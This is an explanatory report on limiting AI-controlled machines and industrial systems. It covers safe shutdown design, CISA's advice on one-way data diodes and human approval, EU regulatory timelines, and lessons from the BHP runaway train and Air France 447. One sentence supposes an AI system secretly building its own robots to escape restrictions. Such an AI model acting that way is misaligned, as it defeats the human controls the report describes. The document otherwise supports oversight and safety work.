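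RAND suggests that a robot shutting down should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe area to wait for repair. Only working navigation software can do this, and an intruder may have replaced it. A simple circuit that cuts the power is harder to corrupt, but it would stop a drone even over a crowd. For machines on the ground, a sensible compromise is to give the software a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds, to look for a safe place before the circuit cuts the power. A drone also needs some way to land or fall slowly without power, which adds weight.

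#### Could governments enforce the restrictions?

Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broad bans would work. People would have to agree that a ban was worth its economic cost, criminals would ignore it, and lawful manufacturers might follow its wording but not its purpose. Inspectors could not examine millions of robots. The researchers therefore want rules that depend on the setting. For example, an office could use a specialised cleaning robot with few formalities, but a military command centre could not. They would also ban armed robots from all civilian uses and consider banning fully autonomous operations that make and deliver hazardous materials.

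All nine restrictions protect lawful robots from misuse. An AI system that secretly built its own robots would ignore them, although it would then face the problem of getting factories, permits and suppliers.

### Advice for industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the machines that could do the most damage. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine represent seven countries. Operational technology means computers that act on the physical world, including the industrial control systems of power stations, waterworks and similar plants.

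The agencies write that large language models, the kind behind Claude and GPT, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they can be unreliable and produce false information. Owners should limit an AI system's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can grow before operators notice them. They should also set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and record an AI system's actions under its own identity so investigators can tell them from an employee's.

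CISA also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. The strictest way to do this is with a data diode, a cable link with a light transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. An AI system can study the readings, but no command can travel back along the link. Many useful jobs require only this one-way flow of data. In the agencies' hypothetical example, an AI system needs years of sensor readings to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, but it doesn't need control over the generator.

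Readings exported through a data diode are stored on computers that are easier to break into than the plant's own. The agencies warn that an intruder could use such data to plan a more precise attack, which fits the PLCBench results. An owner should therefore export only the readings the task requires. A data diode also doesn't stop malware brought in on USB drives, which is how Stuxnet entered Natanz.

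The advice is voluntary, and no one has to report whether they follow it. The agencies also point out that current AI standards mostly concern office computing and that certifying an AI system for safety work can be hard. An owner who wants to follow the advice therefore has few tests to ask a supplier for.

### What European law will require

The European Union has binding rules, but most of the important ones have not taken effect. Its Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers equipment such as factory robots, cranes and excavators. Control systems will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, and machines that learn will have to stay within their defined task and space. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine should be able only to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. This restriction is close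 to the narrow emergency channel that would make RAND's remote shutdown safer.

The Union's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
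| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts |
| 2 August 2028 | Equivalent duties for AI in machinery, through the Machinery Regulation |

The last two lines are separate because the new law took machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements. Perlo, Robey and colleagues had complained in *Embodied AI* (2025) that the AI Act and the machinery rules overlapped confusingly. The European Commission now has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. How well this works will depend on what the Commission writes, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. There are no harmonised standards for AI in machinery yet either, although the regulation's general safety requirements will apply without them.

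The new European Union law also narrows the meaning of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce a danger. The law excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or better performance, so it applies more strictly to AI that guards a machine than to AI that directs one. A camera system that stops a crane when someone walks underneath would count. A program that only decides which container the crane lifts next might not, although an intruder who took it over could send the cargo to the wrong lorry.

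Older systems may also be exempt from the AI Act's duties. A high-risk system already in use on the starting date has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Machinery Regulation does not cover seagoing ships or most road vehicles, which have their own rules. The rules for autonomous freighters include the IMO code, which is still voluntary.

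### When people have to take over

*Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (ATSB, 2022) explains how several safeguards failed on a BHP ore train that controllers derailed on purpose in November 2018. A connector between two of the 268 wagons came apart, and the electronic brakes stopped the train on a slope, as designed. The driver then got out to apply the handbrakes wagon by wagon.

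The train also had conventional air brakes, but the driver had not moved the lever that would have applied them fully. The procedure relied on drivers to remember this step, and BHP had not explained clearly why it mattered. The electronic brakes on the cut-off wagons were running on batteries. After 60 minutes they switched off and released, as designed, and the train began to roll with nobody in the cab.

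An automatic protection system detected the movement and requested braking several times, but it could send those requests only to the electronic brakes, which had just released. This was a common-cause failure, because the second safeguard depended on the equipment it was supposed to back up. Meanwhile, a track crew sent to help had started applying handbrakes to the wrong train, according to The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019).

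The train reached 162 km/h. The controllers switched the points about 40 minutes after it started rolling, and it derailed at 144 km/h. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 wagons and 2 km of track, but nobody was hurt. BHP lost an estimated 55 million Australian dollars a day until it had repaired the line, according to The Independent's *Runaway train travelled at high speed for 56 miles without driver*. The Albany Advertiser's *BHP runaway train disaster* put the total at $300 million.

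The controllers succeeded because they had most of an hour, an empty stretch of desert, and the understanding that losing a train was better than letting it reach a town. But they worked the points over a network from their control room in Perth. An intruder who controlled that network could have stopped them from using the points, and then only people beside the track could have helped. A reliable manual fallback therefore needs equipment that people can operate on site, and people there who have practised using it. BHP now makes drivers complete a form and confirm their actions with the control room before they leave the cab.

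Automation gives operators less practice at handling faults. Suppose ten operators deal with 1,000 faults a year, or 100 each. If software handles 99% of the faults, each operator sees one a year, probably one of the hardest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators recommended more training in manual flying at high altitude.

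CISA and its partners warn that plant staff could lose their manual skills in the same way. They suggest teaching operators to check an AI system against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Regular drills also help, like those that ships' crews hold for steering by hand. An owner could go further and run the plant without its AI system for a few hours each month, which would reveal missing skills and broken manual valves before an emergency. The plant would lose some output each time, and a badly prepared drill could itself cause an accident.

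### Who pays for the limits?

The owner of a machine usually pays for its limits first, then passes on part of the cost.

| Limit | Main costs | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|
| Physical design | Each machine can do fewer jobs | Buyers, and makers of general-purpose robots |
| Hardware interlock | Slower maintenance, and stoppages when a switch fails | Owners and maintenance staff |
| Separate safety system | Extra sensors, computers and valves, regular tests, false shutdowns | Owners, and customers during a shutdown |
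| Software envelope | Lower speed or output | Owners and users |
| Human approval | Wages and delay | Owners, and approvers who take the blame for mistakes |
| Manual fallback | Staff, training and lost output during drills | Owners, or the public through bills and taxes |

Manual fallback is often the most expensive limit because the staff must be paid every year. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness, which costs $500,000 a year at $100,000 each. To cover this, a water company with 50,000 customers would have to charge each of them $10 a year, while one with 2,000 customers would have to charge $250. Small utilities are therefore the most likely to lack manual fallback, and some of them also have the weakest computer security.

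The people a limit protects are often not the ones who pay for it. BHP lost its own train and sales, so it had a strong reason to repair its procedures. A chemical plant's owner saves money by leaving out a second valve, but an explosion would harm the neighbours too. Making owners liable for the damage gives them a reason to buy the valve, but only up to the value of the company, since a bankrupt owner can't pay. A compulsory standard avoids that problem and keeps careless firms from undercutting careful ones. It costs the most where robots are most useful, and Vermeer and colleagues found few, if any, restrictions that would not harm competitiveness.

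One argument for acting early is that designs become harder to change as robots spread. Suppose a separate stop circuit adds $20 to the cost of a new robot. Fitting it to a million robots in the factory would cost $20 million. Fitting it later would cost $170 million if each robot also needed a $150 technician visit, and many owners would never book one.
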